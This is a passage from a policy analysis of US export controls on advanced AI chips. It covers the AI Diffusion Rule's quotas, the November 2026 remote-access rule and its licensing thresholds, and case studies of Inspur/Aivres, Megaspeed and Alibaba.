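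If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorisation. The conditions for validated status covered matters that one company might not control alone. The owner decides whether to sell or move the chips, while the operator may run the building, choose the staff and admit the customers. If only the owner had needed authorisation, a vetted investment company could have handed its chips to an operator that BIS had never examined. For national validated status, BIS did not specify whose quota the chips would use up when the owner and operator were different companies.

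### Universal validated end users

Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 other places could apply for universal status, which covered data centres anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. BIS gave them shares instead of fixed quotas. If T is the total TPP of the AI chips that the company and all its subsidiaries and parents own, the company could place at most

- 0.25 × T outside the United States and the 18 other places,
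- 0.07 × T in any one country outside them, and
- 0.5 × T outside the United States, if it had its headquarters there.

For example, an American cloud company with a million H200s could have put up to 500,000 of them abroad, with at most 250,000 outside the allied countries and at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

A company subject to a fixed limit wants officials to define its group narrowly, but a company with universal status wants a broad definition because its allowance grows with the number of chips the group owns. A subsidiary that owns 100,000 H200s could place 7,000 in Malaysia on its own, or 70,000 if it is counted together with a parent that owns another 900,000.

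BIS included parents and subsidiaries in T but didn't mention sister companies. In a separate exception for chip manufacturing, it defined a firm as including its parents, its subsidiaries and "other subsidiaries of the same parent". Its broadest grouping was for investors. Validated end users had to report Chinese shareholdings, except very small stakes in companies listed on an allied country's stock exchange. To decide whether a stake was small enough, BIS added together the stakes of investors that were affiliated or had "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert". That test would have covered the reseller D if BIS had applied it to buyers.

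### Purchase orders and the country count

A company without validated status that wanted more than the low-volume exception allowed had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until licences for a country totalled 790 million TPP, and then deny further applications. A country could have its allocation as much as doubled, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H200s, if its government gave the United States suitable security assurances.

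BIS planned to base this count on purchase orders. Each application had to cover a single country and include a purchase order, or an equally firm contract, for the actual quantity, though the order could be conditional on the licence. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered, add the TPP of the licensed chips to the country's total and publish the total on a web page. It would therefore count chips when it approved a licence, not when the chips were delivered. Requiring a firm order would discourage speculative applications that could have blocked other vendors' sales. BIS also cut the usual life of a licence for these chips from four years to one.

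Many chip exports did not count against a country's allocation. In an example from the published questions and answers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company's licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. Once the company becomes a national validated end user, it has its own quota, and its new chips no longer count against the country's. Exports to universal validated end users didn't count either, nor did shipments under the low-volume exception, since they needed no licence. One company could use several of these routes, and BIS set no limit on the combined total.

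The Semiconductor Industry Association expected the country allocations to distort the market because companies would apply early and for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. It also expected that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation. India had the same allocation as Luxembourg. These are reasonable objections to a first-come, first-served limit that ignores a country's size. BIS could answer that a large cloud company had good reason to obtain validated status, after which its purchases would no longer count toward the country's limit.

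The association also warned that the same chips could be counted more than once. Under a separate rule of January 2025, BIS presumed that many unfinished chips were powerful AI chips, and these often cross several borders during manufacturing. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP count for 2.7 million against the allocations of the countries they pass through. But BIS had exempted shipments under the manufacturing exception from the country count. That exception covered production by private firms outside D:5 countries and Macau, as long as the finished chips weren't going there. Repeat counting would have affected only shipments that didn't qualify, such as chips sent to a repair centre, because BIS's definition of production doesn't include repair.

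### The headquarters test and Volvo

Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden (JBizNews, *Volvo Dodges U.S. Ban on Chinese Tech, Clears Path for Growth*), one of the 18 places that BIS favoured. But the Chinese car group Geely bought it from Ford in 2010 and still owns most of it. On a plain reading of the rule, Volvo's ultimate parent is therefore in a D:5 country, so Volvo could not have used the exception for allied countries or the low-volume exception, even for a data centre in Gothenburg. It would almost certainly also have failed the vetting for validated end users, which was meant to exclude companies under Chinese ownership, control or influence.

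Volvo could still have applied for a licence, but two BIS review policies would have conflicted. BIS presumed denial for any company with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, and approval for any shipment to one of the 18 places. It didn't state which policy took precedence. If approval had taken precedence, the headquarters test would have had little point, so BIS would probably have presumed denial.

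The Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, has treated Volvo more leniently elsewhere. FDD's *Commerce Department to Allow Volvo Sales Despite Chinese Ownership, Espionage Concerns* (2026) describes a May 2026 agreement that lets Volvo sell its latest cars in the United States despite a ban on Chinese vehicles that connect to the internet. An individual agreement can take account of how much Geely directs Volvo, but the headquarters test ignores this. The test is easier for BIS to apply, though the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS hadn't defined "headquartered" and asked for a way to have a company's controlling headquarters confirmed.

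The licence requirement for companies like Volvo predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies, but its status was in doubt for a year. BIS had used the rule to move the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of its regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it does.

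### Why BIS gave the rule up

BIS objected to the rule as a whole rather than to the way it grouped companies. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The compliance-data company Kharon reported that BIS also argued the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

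The complaint about complexity has some force. BIS used the term "ultimate consignee" in different senses for neighbouring exceptions, and it counted chips at receipt, at licensing or while installed, depending on the route. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the resources to run the system. It also expected the low-volume limit to become outdated quickly, because the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold within two years. With a chip four times as powerful as the H200, the yearly allowance would shrink from 1,700 chips to about 425. BIS meant the limit to cap computing power rather than the number of chips, but a fixed cap does fall behind as the clusters needed for the most advanced models grow. BIS did schedule increases for the national validated end users.

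BIS took much longer to remove the rule than to announce its end. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May, GAO concluded that the announcement that the rule would not be enforced also counted as a rule, so the Commerce Department had to submit it to Congress. BIS removed the rule in November 2026 through its rule on remote access to chips, but kept the manufacturing exception, according to Morrison Foerster.

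## Cloud customers and the November 2026 rule on remote access

The AI Diffusion Rule rationed chips according to who owned or received them. A company that rents time on someone else's chips neither owns nor receives them, and US export controls didn't treat it as a buyer for most of the history of cloud computing.

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held that a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and didn't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. An export sends something abroad, but a cloud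 provider keeps the chip where it is and sends the customer only the results of a calculation.

Rented chips therefore did not count toward a company's total. C, the Shenzhen laboratory in the example group, could have rented 40,000 H200s in Malaysia instead of buying them, and its total would have been zero. Chinese companies began renting chips early. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. In October 2023 another think tank, CNAS (2023), still listed cloud access among the difficult issues that new US controls had left unresolved. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim complained that the AI Diffusion Rule also let restricted companies keep using chips in Malaysia remotely.

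The headquarters test closed only part of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the test covers, for example, a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, but an operator without a Chinese parent could still buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

### Cloud customer checks and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules for American cloud providers that rent out basic computing capacity ("infrastructure as a service"), according to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*. Providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least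 25 percent of it.

This definition combines a control test with an ownership test set at 25 percent, half the usual threshold. If one person owned all of P, the parent of the example group, that person would own all of A and, through P, 40 percent of C, so the same name would appear in the records of both. If thousands of shareholders owned P, no individual would reach 25 percent, and the provider would have to work out who was in control. The proposal covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian operator renting out its own chips would not have had to make these checks.

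In December 2024, the consultancy The Asia Group thought the Commerce Department might update the proposal before the end of the year (*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). The department doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' internet or cloud access to goods under US export controls. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, names two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. As of early December 2026, the Senate doesn't appear to have passed the Act, which would also need the President's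 signature. If it becomes law, BIS would still have to decide how much rented computing power needs a licence and whose rentals to add together.

### What the rule requires

BIS issued its rule on remote access without waiting for the Act. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which lets the Commerce Department bypass much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment only after the rule is in force. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to a BIS press release (2026).

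The rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres but does not restrict renting out their computing power. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export these chips, send them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they are going to a certain kind of data centre. The data centres covered are those that will give access to a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. The data centre can be in any foreign country, and its owner can have any nationality. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

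The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a chip an American company bought and installed in Texas, because the chip has never left the United States. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy group, the Remote Access Security Act is meant to bring some of this remote access under BIS's authority.

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP. Each H200 has 15,832 TPP, so up to 757 of them stay below the threshold. The equivalent is about 574 MI325Xs, or some 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s at roughly 36,000 TPP each. A Chinese company could reportedly license about a hundred times as many H200s, 75,000, for use in China. That figure was a maximum, however, whereas exceeding the 12 million TPP threshold triggers a licence requirement.

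Twelve million TPP is about 757 H200s, which need about one megawatt of data centre capacity. That is tiny next to the largest AI sites, but still enough for serious work. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. That run would take about five months on 757 chips. V3 is now an old model, and the figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a much higher threshold would have let a Chinese laboratory do the same work abroad in weeks without a licence.

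### Knowledge and the duty to check owners

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows when it ships the chips. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A vendor therefore can't protect itself by never asking a Malaysian operator who its customers are.

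BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. This duty is broader than the licence requirement. Suppose C moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore, while P kept its 40 percent stake and its management contract. A proper check would find both the stake and the contract, but C's rented chips would count towards the 12 million TPP only if P were its "ultimate parent", and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is. If C stays in Shenzhen, its rented chips count because its own headquarters is there, regardless of P's stake or contract.

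The rule also covers indirect access, and computing power that a data centre provides "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" one. If an operator rents chips to D, the Singapore reseller, and D lets C use them, the operator counts as serving C, provided that the exporter has knowledge of the arrangement. The wording also seems to fit a case in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), which cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that belonged to a third company, YTL. A vendor that checked only who owned the building would not have found Alibaba.

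A data centre's customers can change after the chips arrive. The export regulations treat a change in a chip's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. If a data centre in Johor starts with Malaysian customers and later gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

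### The recommender exemption and the 90-day deadline

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to choose which products to show and social media companies use to choose posts. It believes these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, whose main businesses depend on such systems.

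It also makes counting harder, because the same H200 can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Suppose A rents 1,400 H200s and says 700 of them run a recommender system. If BIS subtracts those 700, A has 11.1 million TPP and is below the threshold. If BIS counts them, A has 22.2 million and is far above it. Subtracting them would mean relying on A's word or monitoring what the chips are doing, which operators often promise customers not to do.

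Data centres that were giving Chinese companies a significant volume of computing power before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off their supply of new chips. The threat may reflect some doubt about whether BIS can punish a company for continuing an arrangement that was lawful when it began. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable.

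BIS had been more lenient with operators six months earlier. On 31 May, it told bona fide data centre operators that its new guidance didn't require them to stop using, storing or servicing their chips "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). The guidance covered chips for companies with a Chinese parent, not renting to Chinese customers, but an operator could easily have taken it as a sign that existing arrangements were safe.

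### Licences for Malaysia and four other countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It doesn't apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. Before this rule, BIS used the headquarters test mainly to restrict Chinese companies.

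Together, the two requirements and the older one for Chinese-owned companies have different effects on different operators:

| Operator's ultimate parent | New chips for Malaysia | New chips for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, like B's | Licence always needed | Licence always needed |
| American | Licence needed above 12 million TPP for Chinese customers | Licence needed above 12 million TPP for Chinese customers |
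| Any other, such as Malaysian | Licence always needed | Licence needed above 12 million TPP for Chinese customers |

A Malaysian operator buying new chips therefore has to apply for a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. In Malaysia, the threshold matters mainly to American cloud companies and to operators whose chips were there before the rule.

### When several data centres count as one

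BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that pool resources, divide up work and copy data over a network, so that they operate as one. The links can be digital, so distance doesn't matter, and sites in Johor and Jakarta may count as a single data centre. Two halls on the same site may count separately if they have separate networks.

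Large cloud companies are the most exposed, because they commonly copy data between sites and move work to wherever there is spare capacity. If a company rents 70 H200s to Chinese customers at each of twelve linked sites, the total is 840 chips and the company needs a licence. It could avoid needing one by cutting the links, but its service would be somewhat less reliable. An operator might also argue that sites which share work but don't replicate data fall outside the definition, because Morrison Foerster's summary joins the three functions with "and". BIS would presumably reply that such sites can still train one model together, which is what it is trying to control.

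Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from those that serve everyone else. One reason to do so is that in a shared pool, where any job can run on any free chip, it is hard to say how many chips a Chinese customer has access to. An operator with 10,000 H200s might say 500, because its Chinese customers never use more than that at once, while an official might say 10,000.

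The other reason is that the requirement covers chips for use in a data centre above the threshold, apparently whether or not those chips will serve the Chinese customers. A vendor sending eight H200s for a Japanese bank would then need a licence if the same data centre also provides 800 to Chinese companies. One advantage over the limits in earlier sections is that chips from Nvidia, AMD and every other vendor count towards the same 12 million TPP without the vendors having to share their sales records. Each vendor instead has to find out about the data centre's customers.

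### Two customers with 700 chips each

Suppose an unrelated Malaysian operator rents 700 H200s to A, the Shanghai cloud company, and another 700 to C. Each customer has access to 11.1 million TPP, or 22.2 million together. Leaving aside the separate licence requirement for Malaysia, the operator is above the threshold only if BIS adds the two rentals together.

BIS's wording could mean that the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. Its summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of computing power to "companies" with Chinese headquarters, but its explanation refers to a significant volume for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters. Law firms also differ in how they describe the threshold, which is in the new section 744.24 of the regulations. Morrison Foerster writes of more than 12 million TPP going to or for "companies",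 which suggests adding all Chinese customers together, while Wiley Rein writes of that amount going to "an entity", which suggests treating each customer alone. BIS's use of "aggregate" doesn't settle this, because TPP is a measure for a single chip, and even one customer's chips have to be added up.

A third possibility is to add only customers that belong to the same group. The results would be as follows, with 700 H200s for each customer:

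| Customers | All Chinese customers added | Only affiliates added | Each customer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| A and C | Licence | Licence only if P's contract makes C an affiliate | No licence |
| A and an unrelated Shanghai company | Licence | No licence | No licence |

The threshold seems most likely to apply to all Chinese customers combined. It describes what a data centre provides, so the natural total is everything the data centre provides to Chinese companies. BIS took care to stop operators from splitting chips between buildings, which would achieve little if they could split them between customers in one building. Morrison Foerster's suggestion about separating customers also treats the Chinese ones as one group. The singular "an entity" is only weak evidence for counting each customer separately, since lawyers often read a singular noun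 in a regulation as covering several.

The best argument for treating customers separately comes from the rule's purpose. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. Sixteen start-ups renting 50 H200s each would take a data centre over the threshold with 800 chips, though none of them could train such a model with its share. But BIS is also worried about running models, which companies can do on small groups of chips. BIS can also approve the start-ups through case-by-case review.

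Adding together only affiliated customers would make sense for a rule about concentration, but this reading has the least support in the wording. The rule refers to an ultimate parent to decide whether a customer is Chinese, which doesn't imply that two customers with the same parent share a threshold.

Treating A and C separately still carries risks for an operator. If A passes its capacity on to C, C has direct access to 700 chips and indirect access to another 700, which is above the threshold on any reading. The export regulations also prohibit transactions intended to evade a licence requirement, so P could not safely split one order for 1,400 chips between two subsidiaries to avoid needing a licence. The operator would struggle to detect either arrangement from its own records. The safest course is to add up the chips accessed by all its Chinese customers, which also means it doesn't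 have to decide who controls C.

Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues that companies should consider raising in comments to BIS. BIS doesn't appear to have published guidance on either since the rule came out.

### Chips from several operators

Even the broadest reading counts only what one data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides. If C rents 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators, it has access to 7,000 chips, or about 111 million TPP. That is more than nine times the threshold, but no operator has crossed it unless it has other Chinese customers. An operator that has done its due diligence and correctly identified C's owners still has no way to learn about the other nine operators.

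The ten sites might count as linked if C connected them to train one model. But C could also run a separate job at each site, such as answering users' questions with a finished model, without connecting them. A limit on C's total would require somebody to collect rental figures from all the operators, just as the 75,000-chip limit requires somebody to collect sales figures from all the vendors.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how long a customer has the chips, because TPP measures only how fast they can work. A company that rents 1,000 H200s for one day exceeds the threshold, though it gets only 24,000 chip-hours. A company that rents 700 for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours but stays below the threshold if it is the only Chinese customer. A limit on chip-hours would measure the work done more accurately, but an exporter can't know in advance how many hours a customer will use. It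 can at least ask how many chips the data centre plans to set aside.

### Objections and the response in Malaysia

Security analysts broadly agree that renting chips had become the easy way around the chip controls. The Institute for Security and Technology calls it "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy chips directly. It also notes that the Remote Access Security Act would require providers to check their customers much as banks do. The November rule already puts a similar burden on operators abroad, many of which are smaller and less experienced with such checks than the large American cloud companies.

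*AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, objects that restricting remote access would probably also slow AI development in the United States. The paper makes this argument about legislation in Congress, and the objection is more persuasive against that legislation than against the November rule, because a law on remote access could affect data centres on American soil. Under the November rule, American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers abroad, but in the five new licence countries they gain an advantage over local competitors, which have to apply for a licence for every purchase.

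Malaysia has the most at stake among the five. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the sector's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes projects that depend on Chinese companies' demand for AI as most at risk. Lenders had become nervous even before the rule appeared. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported bankers' estimates that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stopped. A smuggling investigation was also in the news, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

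Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Resisting would be risky for Malaysia, because BIS has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Johari has also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centre services for third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. An operator with customers like A and C needs an answer on the second point. The government plans to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it has formal word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes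 alleged re-exports* (2026).

Operators may have to act before they get an answer. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the deadline for existing data centres is 29 days later. An operator that provides 700 H200s each to two Chinese companies must decide by then whether to apply for a licence it may not need or go without one and risk its supply of new chips.

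## Inspur, Megaspeed and Sophgo: buyers linked to other buyers

In three cases since 2023, a link between companies became widely known only after large quantities of chips had shipped. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, reportedly owns part of a Californian company that kept buying Nvidia chips after the United States blacklisted Inspur. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has Chinese origins and a very large Chinese customer. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had no known corporate tie to the telecoms company Huawei, yet a chip made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor.

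### Inspur and its American affiliate

BIS put Inspur Group, then the world's third-largest supplier of servers, on the Entity List in March 2023. Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur* reports that AMD told investors it was seeking clarification of the rules. AMD had reason to ask, because a listing then applied only to the company named, and one Inspur subsidiary, traded on a Chinese stock exchange, had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021.

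BIS took two years to list any of the subsidiaries. In March 2025 it listed six for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). Five were in China and one was in Taiwan.

Aivres, a server maker in California, was not among the six. According to Asia Times, in August 2023 Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit used the name Aivres Systems for a wholly owned American subsidiary it had previously called Inspur Systems. The unit's next annual report, in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held 33 percent of Aivres. Aivres doesn't publicly disclose its owners, so that figure rests on the newspaper's reporting. Some Chinese commentators believe that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology now controls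 all of Aivres, but they cite no official announcement.

Although the shareholdings changed, a New York Times investigation found that Aivres kept the same offices and workforce after the 2023 listing, according to Eastern Mirror. The Times also found that Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026 were worth at least $5.6 billion. Computers with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, made up over $3 billion of that. At an assumed $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, server included, $3 billion would buy 60,000 to 75,000 Blackwell chips, each with more than twice the TPP of an H200.

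Many of these sales may have been lawful. When Nvidia sells to Aivres, nothing leaves the country, because both companies are in the United States. When Aivres ships a server to Malaysia, the headquarters test applies to the recipient, not to Aivres. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the servers later went on to China, which would have required a licence. An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that the company doesn't support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules.

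A 50 percent ownership test would not cover Aivres, in which Inspur reportedly holds a 33 percent stake. BIS's September 2025 rule extending listings to subsidiaries would not cover Aivres whatever the size of the stake, because the rule applies only to foreign companies, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains. A 25 percent ownership test would cover Aivres if the reported stake is right. A control test might too, but the evidence for control is incomplete. Aivres kept the same staff, which suggests that the same people run the business but doesn't show whose instructions they follow. To find out, officials would need to see the shareholder agreement, the rules for appointing directors and any contracts under which Inspur supplies designs, parts or credit.

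Aivres resembles C in the example group, except that no contract letting Inspur run it has come to light.

Aivres was still not on the Entity List in September 2026, and BIS doesn't appear to have added it since. But under the November 2026 rule, most advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence, so BIS can examine many of Aivres's sales regardless of who owns it.

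### Counting chips that pass through resellers

Aivres buys chips to resell, so a per-buyer limit could count them against Aivres, its customers or both. The Wall Street Journal traced one consignment. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built servers for a company in Jakarta. That company then gave INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, access to them. The order was for 32 racks with 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 chips in all. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time.

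Adding up every company's records would give 6,912 chips: 2,304 that Aivres bought, 2,304 that the Jakarta company bought and 2,304 that INF Tech used. An official could avoid this by keeping a running balance for each company:

holdings = chips received − chips passed on.

Aivres's balance would rise to 2,304 chips when Nvidia delivered and fall to zero when the servers left for Jakarta. The Jakarta company's balance would stay at 2,304. If a reseller refused to name its customers, the chips would stay on its balance, so a reseller close to its limit would have good reason to name them. A limit on balances would suit an honest reseller better than a limit on annual purchases, which a busy reseller might reach by March without holding much stock.

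INF Tech's balance would be zero because it never received a chip. If access were counted instead, its balance would be about 83 million TPP, at roughly 36,000 TPP per chip. The total is almost seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A new delivery of this kind would now need a licence because of both the customer and the country.

Vendors often can't see this far down the chain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said the users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers". If BIS applied a per-buyer limit using only Nvidia's direct sales, it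 would count these chips against the manufacturers and learn little about who ended up with them.

### Who owned Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of the companies that bought through Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through Aivres, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The newspaper traced Megaspeed's origins to 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors.

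*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) describes the later owners shown in Singapore's company records. The company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it was renamed Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is also the name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November 2023 a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, took over all of Megaspeed's shares. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both companies.

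Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to its 2024 accounts (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). These companies are easy to add together, because Megaspeed, its subsidiaries and Swiftdata would normally be one buyer under a 50 percent ownership test. The dispute is over whether that buyer was Singaporean or Chinese, and whether its chips should count towards a Chinese company's total.

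The register suggests that, for the headquarters test, Megaspeed is based in Singapore. It would count as Chinese if people in China actually ran it, or if Swiftdata had a Chinese parent company. Personal ownership by a Chinese citizen would not be enough, because the BIS test depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, not on a shareholder's citizenship.

Senator Ruben Gallego pressed Jensen Huang on this at the hearing, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Gallego described Huang Le Limited as Alice Huang's holding company and pointed out that the United States announced the headquarters test in October 2023. The test took effect in November, the same month that Swiftdata took over. That timing is a reason to ask for the share purchase agreement, but it doesn't show who was behind Swiftdata. Jensen Huang said he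 had never heard of the holding company and recalled Megaspeed as "a Singaporean company with Singaporean owner". He said ownership was not the reason Nvidia later stopped selling to Megaspeed.

The register was also a poor guide to who ran the company. It lists Alice Huang as a director only until November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

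### Alibaba's payments to Megaspeed

Alibaba's link to Megaspeed is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns through a Cayman Islands holding company. Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and corporate records show a prepayment of up to about $474 million that June, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and Reuters. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for renting AI computing power. Apex also had a financing arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, secured by computer equipment and intellectual property.

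In December 2026, Reuters described internal records that show a much larger business. They include billions of dollars in refundable deposits from Apex and agreements for computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Reports about Megaspeed now contain several large sums that measure different things:

| Amount | Period | What it covers | Reported in |
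|---|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | Up to October 2025 | Purchases of Nvidia chips | World Trade Scanner |
| At least $4.6 billion | 2023 to November 2025 | Nvidia hardware imported through affiliates | Liang |
| About $4.2 billion | Not stated | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies | Radar Digital |
| About $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions | The Straits Times |

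Adding these amounts would count many chips more than once. A single server could be an export for Aivres, an import for Speedmatrix and security for a payment from Apex. The $13.3 billion also includes about $300 million of cloud contracts between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, which add no chips to the group's total.

The import figure is the best basis for a count because it covers only hardware. At the same assumed price of $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy 92,000 to 115,000 chips, more than one Chinese company's reported allowance of 75,000 H200s. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (Chuah, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025, so a limit on each shipment would not have capped the total.

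### Which facts would settle whose buyer Megaspeed was

Megaspeed's origins matter only if 7Road or its investors kept some power over it, since a company with Chinese founders can still make its own decisions. Investigators would want to know who paid for Swiftdata's shares, whether anyone has an option to buy them and who can dismiss the director. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. Even if they are right, they would have to show that someone else could direct Megaspeed's purchases through her.

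Funding is more relevant to whether Apex and Megaspeed should count as the same buyer. Apex's known prepayment of $474 million is about a tenth of the value of the hardware that Megaspeed imported. If nearly all of the $4.2 billion in advance payments went to Megaspeed, the share would be about nine-tenths. A customer that prepays a tenth of the cost looks like an ordinary large customer, but one that prepays nearly all of it may be able to decide which chips to buy and where to install them. Security over the equipment is weaker evidence of control, since a bank could ask for the same without running the business.

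Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented much of its computing infrastructure to Alibaba. Under a limit based on who uses the chips, officials would still need the rental contracts to find out how many chips Alibaba could use, but they wouldn't need to know who owned Swiftdata. BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba in China. If Alibaba received all of them, counting even a few thousand rented chips would take it over a limit of 75,000.

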